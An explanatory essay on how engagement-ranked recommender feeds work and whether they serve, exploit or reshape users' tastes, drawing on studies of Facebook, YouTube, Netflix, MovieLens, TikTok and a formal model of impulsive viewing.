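# How engagement-optimising technology shapes users' judgements of quality and value

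## How feeds choose what people see, and what it means to judge something good

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as posts on Facebook, the next video on YouTube or films on a Netflix home page. The ordered list is the user's feed. Companies train these systems largely on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Engagement ranking orders items by the engagement a model predicts for them. Some chatbots learn in a related way, from users' approval of their answers.

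People disagree about how these systems affect their users. The systems may serve tastes that users already have, exploit weaknesses in their judgement, or change what they find good. All three can produce very similar usage statistics, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how feeds are made and some care about what a click is evidence of.

### From millions of items to one list

Platforms keep many details of how their recommenders work private, but the outline is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and repeatedly found the same four stages.

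The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Unlike the later stages, which depend on the user, moderation is typically the same for everyone.

Candidate generation then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to a few hundred that might interest one user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a small, fast model makes a rough selection before a larger model assesses the candidates more carefully in the next stage. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes a "lightweight model" that picks about 500 posts.

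In the ranking stage, the system scores each surviving item using predictions about the user's behaviour, then sorts the items by score. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, explains that the models base these predictions mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts, much as an insurer prices a driver by the record of comparable drivers. For posts from accounts the user does not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of how long the user will look at the post and whether they will like it, share it, click "Show more" or take a screenshot.

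Ranking assesses each item separately, so the top of the list may be ten posts about the same scandal. Re-ranking corrects this. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from one author. Variety is partly a commercial aim too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that a monotonous feed may hold people's attention better today but worse over the long run.

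### Scoring two posts

Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} = {} & 1\cdot\Pr(\text{like}) + 3\cdot\Pr(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot\Pr(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6\cdot\Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot\Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot\Pr(\text{clickbait})
\end{aligned}
$$

Pr is a probability between 0 and 1, and dwell time is how long the user spends on the item. The weights are illustrative. The first line adds up predicted engagement, and the second lowers the score when the item shows signs of being a type of content the platform tries to show less.

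In an invented example, two posts compete for the same user's attention. One is a clear, well-researched explainer on why local rents have risen. The other is a shaky video of two strangers quarrelling in a car park. If asked to compare them, the user would call the explainer much better work. Dwell time in this example is measured in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Explainer: prediction | Explainer: points | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: points |
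|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **2.39** | | **2.63** |

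The quarrel video ranks first even though the user is twice as likely to "like" the explainer and penalties remove more than a third of the video's points. This is because the video is good at drawing comments and shares. Cutting the weight on shares from 10 to 5 reverses the order, with the explainer on 2.24 and the quarrel on 2.13, without any change to the posts or the user.

So the choice of weights matters a great deal. Twitter published part of its code in 2023, and the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reported how Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, interpreted an accompanying file. By his reading, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that platforms adjust their weights often, and that Twitter had already revised the file once since releasing it.

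The basic scoring method has changed less. The trade outlet PPC Land (2026) reported that X, formerly Twitter, published new code for its For You feed in January 2026. In the version that X (2026) released in May, the score is still a weighted sum, now over fifteen predicted user actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. A later step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

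Thorburn and colleagues stress that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", referring to the second line of the formula. But that line provides only limited quality control. The penalties catch fakes, clickbait and bad news sources, but not a dull song or a lazy comedy sketch, and the formula contains no term for how good the user would think the content is.

### What a click is evidence of

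Meta begins its description of the Facebook feed by saying it wants people to see "content you enjoy and find interesting", but two sentences later it refers to content they are "most likely to engage with". This shift from enjoyment to engagement is easy to miss. People often take a click as evidence that someone chose the item, enjoyed it, thinks it is good and would approve of their own desire for it, but any of these can be true without the others.

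Sometimes it is doubtful whether a user has even made a choice. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on the next for twelve seconds, and gives six possible explanations, all of which the system would record as the same twelve seconds. The viewer may like such videos and want more. The second video may merely have been eye-catching, and the viewer may have no preference between the two, think the second a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and want something else. The viewer's spouse may have started talking, or the viewer may have been hate-watching.

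YouTube's engineers ran into several of these gaps. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) describes a tennis fan who looks for match footage, clicks on one misleading thumbnail after another, and enjoys none of the videos, which only show people in bedrooms talking about the match. The company therefore added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views promptly fell by 20%. But people also sit up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five. It also trained a model to predict the ratings of people who had not answered.

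Star ratings still left a problem, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube now brings in human evaluators, whose assessments train further models. A judgement of quality is a person's assessment of how good something is. The satisfied flat-earth viewer presumably judges the video to be good, and that judgement is wrong. An outsider can fairly confidently call someone's judgement of a factual video wrong, but it is much less obvious what it would mean to be wrong about a pop song.

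In more ordinary cases, too, people's enjoyment of something can differ from their judgement of its quality. Plenty of people love a soap opera they consider badly written, or admire a novel they struggled to finish. Someone may also think a thriller series is superb but wish, at two in the morning, that they felt less drawn to the next episode.

### Revealed, stated and considered preference

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what they infer a person wants from what she does. *Compass* (2026), which develops a tool for adjusting social media feeds, traces the use of clicks and watch time back to this idea. Stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked. Considered preference is what she wants on reflection and endorses wanting.

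The last of these owes much to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away has a second-order desire that conflicts with a first-order one. Brown, whose own concern is authenticity, adds an observation that the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s. Someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell, without asking, whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

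Asking people what they want is also an imperfect measure, because they can answer hastily or in ways that make them look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) treat stated preferences as a proxy for what people would choose after careful thought, which is reasonable if those limits are kept in mind. To reduce flattering answers, they had participants design a news feed for an invented persona instead of for themselves. Considered preferences are harder to measure than stated or revealed ones, and no platform has a direct record of them.

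Stated preferences now reach feeds by several routes besides YouTube's star ratings. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that since October Facebook users have been able to type what they want to see more or less of, and that the system may ask follow-up questions when people mark a post as interesting or not. Few people might use these controls. On platforms that let people build a feed from scratch, only a small fraction do, according to *Compass*.

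### A different menu, different behaviour or a different taste

Suppose true-crime videos made up a tenth of someone's viewing in January and nearly half by December. She may have developed a taste for true crime. A taste is a lasting disposition to enjoy some kinds of thing more than others, so if hers has changed, she should also be more drawn to true crime than before on another streaming service or in a bookshop.

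But the system may instead have started showing her more true crime. If she kept choosing from the list as she always had, her viewing would shift even though she hadn't changed. In an intermediate case, her behaviour changes but her taste doesn't. For example, if the company switches on autoplay or enlarges the thumbnails, she might watch more of something she likes just as much as before.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give this a mathematical form. At step *t* the system shows items $a_t$. The user has some level of interest $\mu_t(a)$ in each item *a*, and responds with feedback $c_t$, such as clicks. Two things may then change:

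$$
\theta_{t+1} \text{ depends on } (\theta_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad \mu_{t+1} \text{ may depend on } (\mu_t, a_t, c_t),
$$

where $\theta_t$ is the system's internal model of the user. Jiang and colleagues use "filter bubble" for the limited selection that the system serves, which is a matter of $a_t$, and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, which is a matter of $\mu_t$. A platform has records of $a_t$ and $c_t$. It has to guess at $\mu_t$.

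The case in between fits the same scheme. In their simulations, a fixed curve, $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, converts interest into the chance of a click, so an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance and an interest of 1 gives about 73%. Autoplay could be thought of as changing this curve. If it raised the chance of a click at an interest of 0 to 73%, the log would look the same as if the person's interest had risen to 1.

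Such confusions can easily arise in real data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary intervention had effects that continued after it ended. The researchers favour the explanation that the system updated its model of the users with new information from the intervention, rather than that users had formed habits. They argue that habit should have produced more of people's old viewing patterns, whereas exposure shifted in a structured way across 38 categories of content. The shifts they describe were small. For example, among users with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity content, its share of the feed rose by 1% to 2% in relative terms. Still, an analyst who had only the viewing figures might well have reported a change of taste.

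Even the immediate effect of a recommendation is easy to overstate. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, breaks down the difference in viewing associated with a recommendation. It attributes 51.3% to selection, because people were already more inclined to watch the recommended titles. Another 41.9% comes from targeting, since a recommendation influences the people who receive it more than it would influence others. The remaining 6.8% is the effect of showing a title to just anyone. Crediting the recommender with the whole difference would therefore roughly double its estimated effect on viewing, and these figures don't measure whether people's tastes changed.

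Better measurement could separate the three effects. To isolate the menu's effect, researchers need to know what the system showed each person as well as what she picked. If she still picks true crime at the old rate from comparable lists, the menu explains the change. Such records have gaps, however. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing news recommenders, found that the logged recommendation lists accounted for only a modest share of clicks, and it advises platforms against using clicks alone to measure preference. To test the effect on behaviour, researchers can give everyone the same items in the same plain layout, with autoplay off, and see whether the difference goes away.

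To test whether feeds change people's taste, researchers have to measure it outside the platform. They would randomly assign people to different feeds for some months and have them rate a fixed set of items before and after, with like counts hidden and separate questions about enjoyment and quality. They would then collect the ratings again long after the feeds had gone back to normal. A difference between the groups that lasted until then would be good evidence that the feeds had changed people's taste.

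Discovering an existing taste can look like a change in taste. Someone who loves jazz after a feed offers it may have been disposed to like it all along. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their own preferences from what they consume. Varied exposure teaches them a good deal, while exposure to similar things teaches them little and can leave mistaken beliefs about their tastes uncorrected. Ratings of unfamiliar items would mix discovery with taste change. Ratings of things a person already knew well are probably a safer guide to taste change, since she had less left to learn about them.

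Five views of how engagement-driven systems affect people's judgement recur in the literature. One is that feeds serve tastes people already have and help them find more of what suits them. Another is that feeds exploit impulse, so that people consume a great deal they would not choose on reflection. A third is that repeated exposure changes people's tastes until they come to like what the system shows them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen and others worry that scores and popularity counts can replace people's own standards for what is good. Finally, some writers, including Graff (2025) in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, argue that the wrong lies in how these systems steer attention, which can leave people acting for reasons unconnected to their own plans and commitments.

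## The view that feeds serve tastes people already have

Defenders of engagement-driven feeds cite people's behaviour as evidence. Nobody has to open Instagram, and rival apps are a tap away, yet hundreds of millions of people come back every day. *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*, a City A.M. opinion piece, makes the argument in its title and objects to headlines implying that people "are all irrational and do not know what is truly good" for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also published the piece.

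Defenders of this view can accept that not every click is considered, because they need only claim that choices are better evidence of taste than what people say. Someone who tells a survey that she wants more documentaries gives up nothing by saying so and may like how the answer sounds, but watching a dating show takes up an evening she could have spent on something else. She also makes thousands of such choices, in moods and circumstances that no questionnaire would cover. Over a long record, the accidents that make a single click hard to interpret, such as a spouse starting to talk during a video, mostly cancel out. Errors that all lean the same way, as lapses of self-control might, do not.

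Critics who disregard users' choices need another standard, and they will most likely use their own taste. Suppose a nurse comes off a night shift and watches *Love Is Blind*, a Netflix dating show, instead of the coral reef documentary next to it on the screen. A critic who thinks she chose badly needs evidence from her, such as regret the next morning or a different choice when she is rested. Without it, the critic is only expressing a preference for documentaries, and acting on that preference would be paternalism.

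Similar complaints greeted older media. In 1800 William Wordsworth protested that "frantic novels" were causing readers to neglect the great older writers. In the 1930s the philosopher Theodor Adorno argued that mass-produced music, much of it on the radio, was making people worse listeners, and in 1961 Newton Minow, the chief American broadcasting regulator, called television "a vast wasteland". Parents now worry that their children don't read enough novels. This history gives critics good reason to distrust their own alarm, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier alarms were false. The people who now judge novels and television harmless grew up with them, and might not notice if these media had made everyone's judgement worse.

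### Finding what people could not have found alone

The defence is stronger when it rests on helping users find things rather than on what they click. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, and no subscriber can look into more than a few of them. Popularity charts and average ratings help only to the extent that people agree about what is good. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested this in an online experiment that paid participants more for finding products that suited them. Average ratings raised earnings when everyone ranked the products the same way. When tastes differed, they left mean earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. Ratings filtered by type of consumer did help, as did algorithmic recommendations.

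Critics often reply that personal ranking confines people to a narrow range. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) found in a simulation that users narrow their range even without recommendations. For example, a viewer who liked one heist film can be fairly confident that she will like another, but knows much less about whether she would like a Korean family drama, so she may keep choosing heist films. In the simulation, recommendations reduced this narrowing but also made users more like one another.

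The most informative experiment with real viewers took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get predictions of how they would rate others. The site doesn't show films. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) wanted to separate the effect of bringing a film to someone's attention, which they call exposure, from the effect of giving her information about whether she would like it.

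For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them, in ranked order, into sets of three. They randomly assigned one film from each set to a control group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a recommendation group. This gave each user three groups of 250 films with nearly the same predicted appeal, so the researchers could compare how the same user behaved towards each group.

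When a user visited the site, a survey showed her the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation groups. If she hadn't seen a film, she guessed what rating she would give it and said how sure she was. The researchers used her answers to measure her beliefs about the films. They needed the exposure-only group because asking about a film also brought it to her attention. The site's "top picks", a row of eight films at the top of the home page, came only from the recommendation group. Control films appeared in neither the survey nor the top picks. The study ran from March to October 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

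The researchers' preferred estimates cover only sets of three films in which the user had come across at least one through the survey or the top picks. Users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure-only films and 3.2% of the recommended films. Seeing a poster in a survey had little effect on whether users watched a film, while recommendation more than doubled the chance.

These figures count a film as watched only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date within the study. When the researchers counted any new rating as a viewing, they got 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%, which would mean exposure accounted for almost half the effect. But a survey can easily prompt people to rate a film they saw years ago, so the stricter measure is probably better.

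The survey answers help explain the result. Users were likelier to watch a film if they expected to like it and felt sure about that. On average, recommendations changed neither their expectations nor their certainty, but the users who were most unsure at first moved their expectations about a twentieth of a star closer to the site's prediction, on a five-star scale. This shift is tiny, but the researchers could measure it only for films that people still hadn't watched, so they probably missed the cases where a recommendation was most convincing. Recommending a film also led people to find out more about it, raising the chance that a user opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), adds that information influences viewing especially strongly among less experienced users.

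All this fits the defenders' account, but the experiment's main outcome was watching, and a recommendation could raise watching without raising enjoyment. In the 402 cases where the researchers could check, people's ratings after watching matched their earlier guesses on average. This is some evidence that they chose with a fair idea of what they would get.

MovieLens also has nothing to sell. Aridor and colleagues point out that a company could use the same influence to steer people towards whatever earns it most. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that an intermediary that profits from sales may recommend a product even to some consumers whom the product suits badly.

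### What recommendation is worth on Netflix

The best recent estimate for a commercial service comes from *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, the Netflix study that separated selection, targeting and exposure. The researchers also estimated what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender. They fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, then recalculated viewing with different recommendations. In the model, a user watches at most one title a day, and each title's appeal to her depends on her viewing history and increases if the title is recommended to her.

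Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The last column uses a standard index of concentration, which rises as fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older method of personalisation, typical of 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

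These are simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment that varied how prominent different kinds of title were. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The results support the matching argument. A popularity list would lose viewers and concentrate the remaining viewing on a few hits. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most, because they appeal strongly to a sizeable group that might not otherwise find them.

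However, the losses are smaller than one might expect. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which analyses an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, estimates that 80% of viewing hours come from recommendations, but that random recommendations would cut engagement, measured as days with any viewing, by only 16%. Hours and days are different measures, but most people would apparently still find something to watch.

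The engagement figures can't show whether they would enjoy it as much. Someone who watches on 12% fewer evenings may have missed some good films or slept more. The Netflix researchers, most of whom hold a financial stake in the company, expect higher retention to reflect a greater benefit to subscribers, but decline to say precisely how much recommendations are worth to subscribers.

### What people would pay to stay, and to see everyone leave

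Economists can measure what a free service is worth to someone more directly by finding the smallest payment she would accept to give it up. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* with American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. From those who would accept $102 or less (a cut-off reported by City A.M.), they randomly chose a group to pay to deactivate and compared it with the rest.

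The people who left spent less time online and more time with friends and family, as well as more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported greater well-being. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than the comparison group did. They also put a lower price on giving it up again, by 14% according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

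Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may therefore overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. A defender can reply that these people had just learned what a month without Facebook was like and still wanted about 86% of the original price to repeat it. The comparison also excluded those most attached to Facebook, who had asked for more than $102.

But someone who would demand a lot of money to leave a service isn't necessarily glad it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, observe that researchers usually ask people to compare using an app with being off it while everyone else stays on. They put three scenarios to American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. In the first, only the student herself would leave the app, for four weeks. In the second, she would leave after the researchers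 had offered to pay all the other participating students at her university to leave too. In the third, she would choose whether to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including her own.

For each scenario, the students chose repeatedly between money and the app, and the researchers raised or lowered the sum until they had narrowed each student's price to a $20 range. A computer would set the actual offer independently of their answers, so a student who exaggerated her price risked missing a deal she wanted. The scenarios for a whole university would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of its students. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%.

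| Average valuation of four weeks off the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after the others receive offers to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last scenario, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone off the app, themselves included.

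A user can, without contradiction, want $55 to leave an app and also be willing to pay to make it disappear. A student may dislike her college's annual ball and still buy a ticket because all her friends will be there and will talk about it for weeks. She would rather go than stay at home alone, but she would prefer that there were no ball at all. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on an app that they would prefer not to exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

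Bursztyn and colleagues write a person's benefit as $u(x, X)$, where *x* is 1 if she uses the app and 0 if she doesn't, and *X* is the share of other people who use it. They set her benefit in a world without the app, $u(0,0)$, to zero. For a free app,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{price for leaving alone} &= u(1,X) - u(0,X), \\
\text{value of the app's existence} &= u(1,X) - u(0,0) = u(1,X).
\end{aligned}
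$$

A user is trapped when $u(0,X) < u(1,X) < 0$. On the TikTok averages, $u(1,X)$ is −24 and the payment she would need to quit while others stay is 55, so $u(0,X)$ is −79. The average user in the study therefore loses $24 from TikTok's existence while she uses it, and would lose $79 if she alone gave it up. These estimates are rough because fellow students are only part of anyone's social network, but they show how a user can demand a large payment to quit a product whose existence makes her worse off.

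Users can be caught in the trap even if they have self-control and accurate beliefs. Pointing this out isn't paternalistic, because the evidence against the apps comes from choices their own users made with money at stake.

A defender of this view can reasonably question whether the result extends to other users. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the apps more. Asked hypothetically, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. So many users outside the study may be in the trap too, but the average loss of $6 for Instagram could easily become a gain in a more representative sample.

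The $39 for TikTok is also odd. If students want that much to leave after their classmates have received offers to leave, they must still value the app with few classmates on it. Yet on average they would pay to have it closed to everyone, themselves included. Taken at face value, the figures imply that students enjoy TikTok much more when their classmates are absent. Bursztyn and colleagues note that this is consistent with other evidence that people like to have what others lack. But perhaps students choosing for a whole university were partly expressing disapproval of TikTok, or of how much time other people spend on it.

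The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by repeating the experiment with map apps such as Google Maps. On average, users still wanted a large payment before they would agree to a shutdown for everyone, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies is an unlikely explanation. Disapproval of social media in particular could still explain the earlier result, since many people think TikTok is bad for the young and hardly anyone thinks that about maps.

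Even if the trap is real, a defender can say that it comes from the network of users and could arise just as well on an app with a chronological feed. Someone may wish Instagram would disappear and still like the posts its feed picks while she is on it. This reply seems right to me as a defence of ranking, but anyone who makes it can no longer argue that daily visits prove a benefit. It also doesn't show that people like what the feed picks, which researchers can test only by changing the feed while people stay on the app.

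## The view that feeds exploit impulse against considered judgement

Many critics of feeds think that people spend a lot of time on things they don't much value, and that engagement ranking encourages this. They think users' standards stay the same. Someone who watches a video of a car-park quarrel to the end still thinks an explainer about rents is better, and would pick it if she stopped to think. But the ranking system predicts, from her behaviour and that of similar users, what will keep her watching when she doesn't stop to think. Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires in this way.

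If the critics are right, the user's taste hasn't changed, so she should go back to choosing what she values once something interrupts the impulse, such as a pause between videos or a time limit she has set herself.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or she may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If he judges by how much she has eaten, he will refill it either way. He could safely do that if the bowl held salad. Feeds can resemble either food, and Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when a platform that judges by consumption will make its users worse off.

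### A model of one more video

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and describes her session with four quantities:

- *v*, the average value of an item to her reflective self while she still wants to watch.
- *q*, the span of her interest, which is the probability after each item that she still wants another.
- *p*, the pull of the content, which is the probability that an item makes her carry on impulsively. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
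- *W*, her outside option, which is what she would get from spending the time on something else.

A session has two parts. In the first, the user watches because she wants to, and she gains *v* from each item and gives up *W* to watch it. After each item, she has had enough with probability 1 − *q*, so this part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.

In the second part she gets nothing more from the content, but she can leave only when an item fails to trigger her impulse to continue. With probability *p* she watches one unwanted item, with probability *p*² a second, and so on. The average overshoot is therefore *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*), and each of these items costs her *W*. Writing *T* for the length of the session and *S* for its net worth to her reflective self,

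$$
E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.
$$

Her reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only while E[*S*] is not negative.

Suppose *W* is 1 and the feed starts with *v* = 2, *q* = 0.9 and no pull. The table shows what happens when the company changes the content in various ways.

| Feed | *v* | *q* | *p* | Session length | Worth to the user |
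|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that interests her for longer | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Content with some pull | 2 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Content with strong pull | 2 | 0.90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Thinner content, spread over more items | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 8 |

Raising *q* to 0.95 doubles both the session's length and its worth. Raising *p* to 10/11 also doubles the length, but makes the session worthless. A company that measured only session length would consider both changes equally successful. If it then raised the pull any further, the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, sessions are always longest when they are worth nothing to the user. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

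In March 2026, the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But in the model, a company that wanted only to please its users could end up with the same product, because it observes *T* and has to guess at *S*.

The last row of the table shows that session length can mislead even when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a viewer who wants to see each part of a long series of instructional videos, but would have been better off with one short video.

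Pull is not always bad, because gripping videos are often better. Suppose that value rises with pull, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The user then does best when *p* is about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items worth 14.7 to her. Up to that point, longer sessions are a sign that she is better off. Beyond it, the company can keep lengthening sessions to about 29.5 items, when they are again worth nothing to her.

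Companies could test which case they are in by surveying users to see whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. They could also count how many people come at all. Suppose the original example had a second user with better things to do, whose *W* is 1.2. If *p* rises to 8/9, the first user stays for 18 items and still gains a little, but the second stops coming. Longer sessions among fewer users would therefore suggest that impulse is keeping people on the feed. Companies could also insert a pause into the feed. People who still want to watch will carry on after it, while those who had continued only on impulse will tend to leave.

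Giving people more options may not help, because each option is another chance to trigger an impulsive click. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering one, there is a 65% chance that at least one thumbnail on a screen of ten will. In an extended version of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number of options that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though there are exceptions.

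The model is deliberately simple. It treats items as independent, whereas a real feed may respond to what the user has just watched. It also holds her tastes fixed, unlike models in which exposure changes them. Finally, it assumes she knows the average value of a visit, so the feed can never leave her worse off than staying away would. If she thought *p* was 0.9 when it was 0.92, she would expect to gain 1 from each visit but would lose 1.5.

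### Does the reflective self deserve the last word?

Kleinberg and colleagues also choose to count the reflective self's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences. A critic can object that impulse is a good source of value too. Someone who laughs at a video of a dog falling into a pond has enjoyed herself, even if she would never have planned to watch it. When she reflects on what to watch, she may be too high-minded and choose only documentaries.

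Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a more general version of this objection. Economists who know that people choose inconsistently often treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts the person's choices, and they think this is a poor account of human psychology. If there is no such agent, there may be no fact about what a user "really" wanted to watch.

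*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a reply to this argument, defends reconstructing preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. Suppose a woman intends to be asleep by eleven, believes that another episode will ruin the next day, and watches it anyway. We can say that her attitudes clash without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. However, that doesn't settle which attitude she should change. She could resolve the clash by going to bed or by deciding that sleep matters less than she thought.

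The objection also has a limited effect on the model. The calculation assigns no value to items watched on impulse after the user has had enough. If each of them gave her 0.5 of pleasure, the 20-item session with strong pull would be worth 5 instead of 0, and she would tolerate more pull before quitting. But raising the pull would still make her worse off unless the impulsive pleasure were at least as great as *W*, in which case she would have no reason to wish she had stopped.

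A better reply is to look for cases where users themselves choose between their impulses and their considered judgement. If someone arranges in advance to be locked out of an app, pays for the lock and keeps it for months, she has already judged that she should limit her use, and critics of feeds don't need a theory of her true self to say so.

### Paying to be locked out

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for this kind of behaviour in an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

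In one experiment, a randomly chosen group received a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and in most cases she couldn't immediately override it. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Nobody received a reward for setting limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. The group as a whole used the apps for 22 minutes less per day over twelve weeks, a fall of 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

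In a separately randomised treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The researchers take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow.

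They then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that people would use the apps for 48 minutes less per day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the 22-minute direct effect of the limits because the model assumes that unplanned use now forms habits that lead to more use later. Unlike the 22-minute figure, the estimate depends on this and other assumptions.

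Participants varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy paper that revisits the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

The results partly answer the objection about the priggish reflective self. A participant who found her limits too strict could have loosened them for the following day, and most people kept theirs for months. But she always had to decide in advance, and the benefits of keeping the limits were modest. The group with limits reported using their phones less compulsively, but their overall well-being rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The group that received payments improved by 0.09, mainly because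 they could concentrate better, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A defender of impulse can fairly say that the lost minutes on Instagram can't have been much worse than whatever replaced them.

Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and stress that people can overuse a product and still gain from it overall. The Kleinberg model leads to the same conclusion. In the worked example, when *p* is about 0.82, unwanted items make up 31% of a session, but the session is still worth 5.5, just over half its value without the pull.

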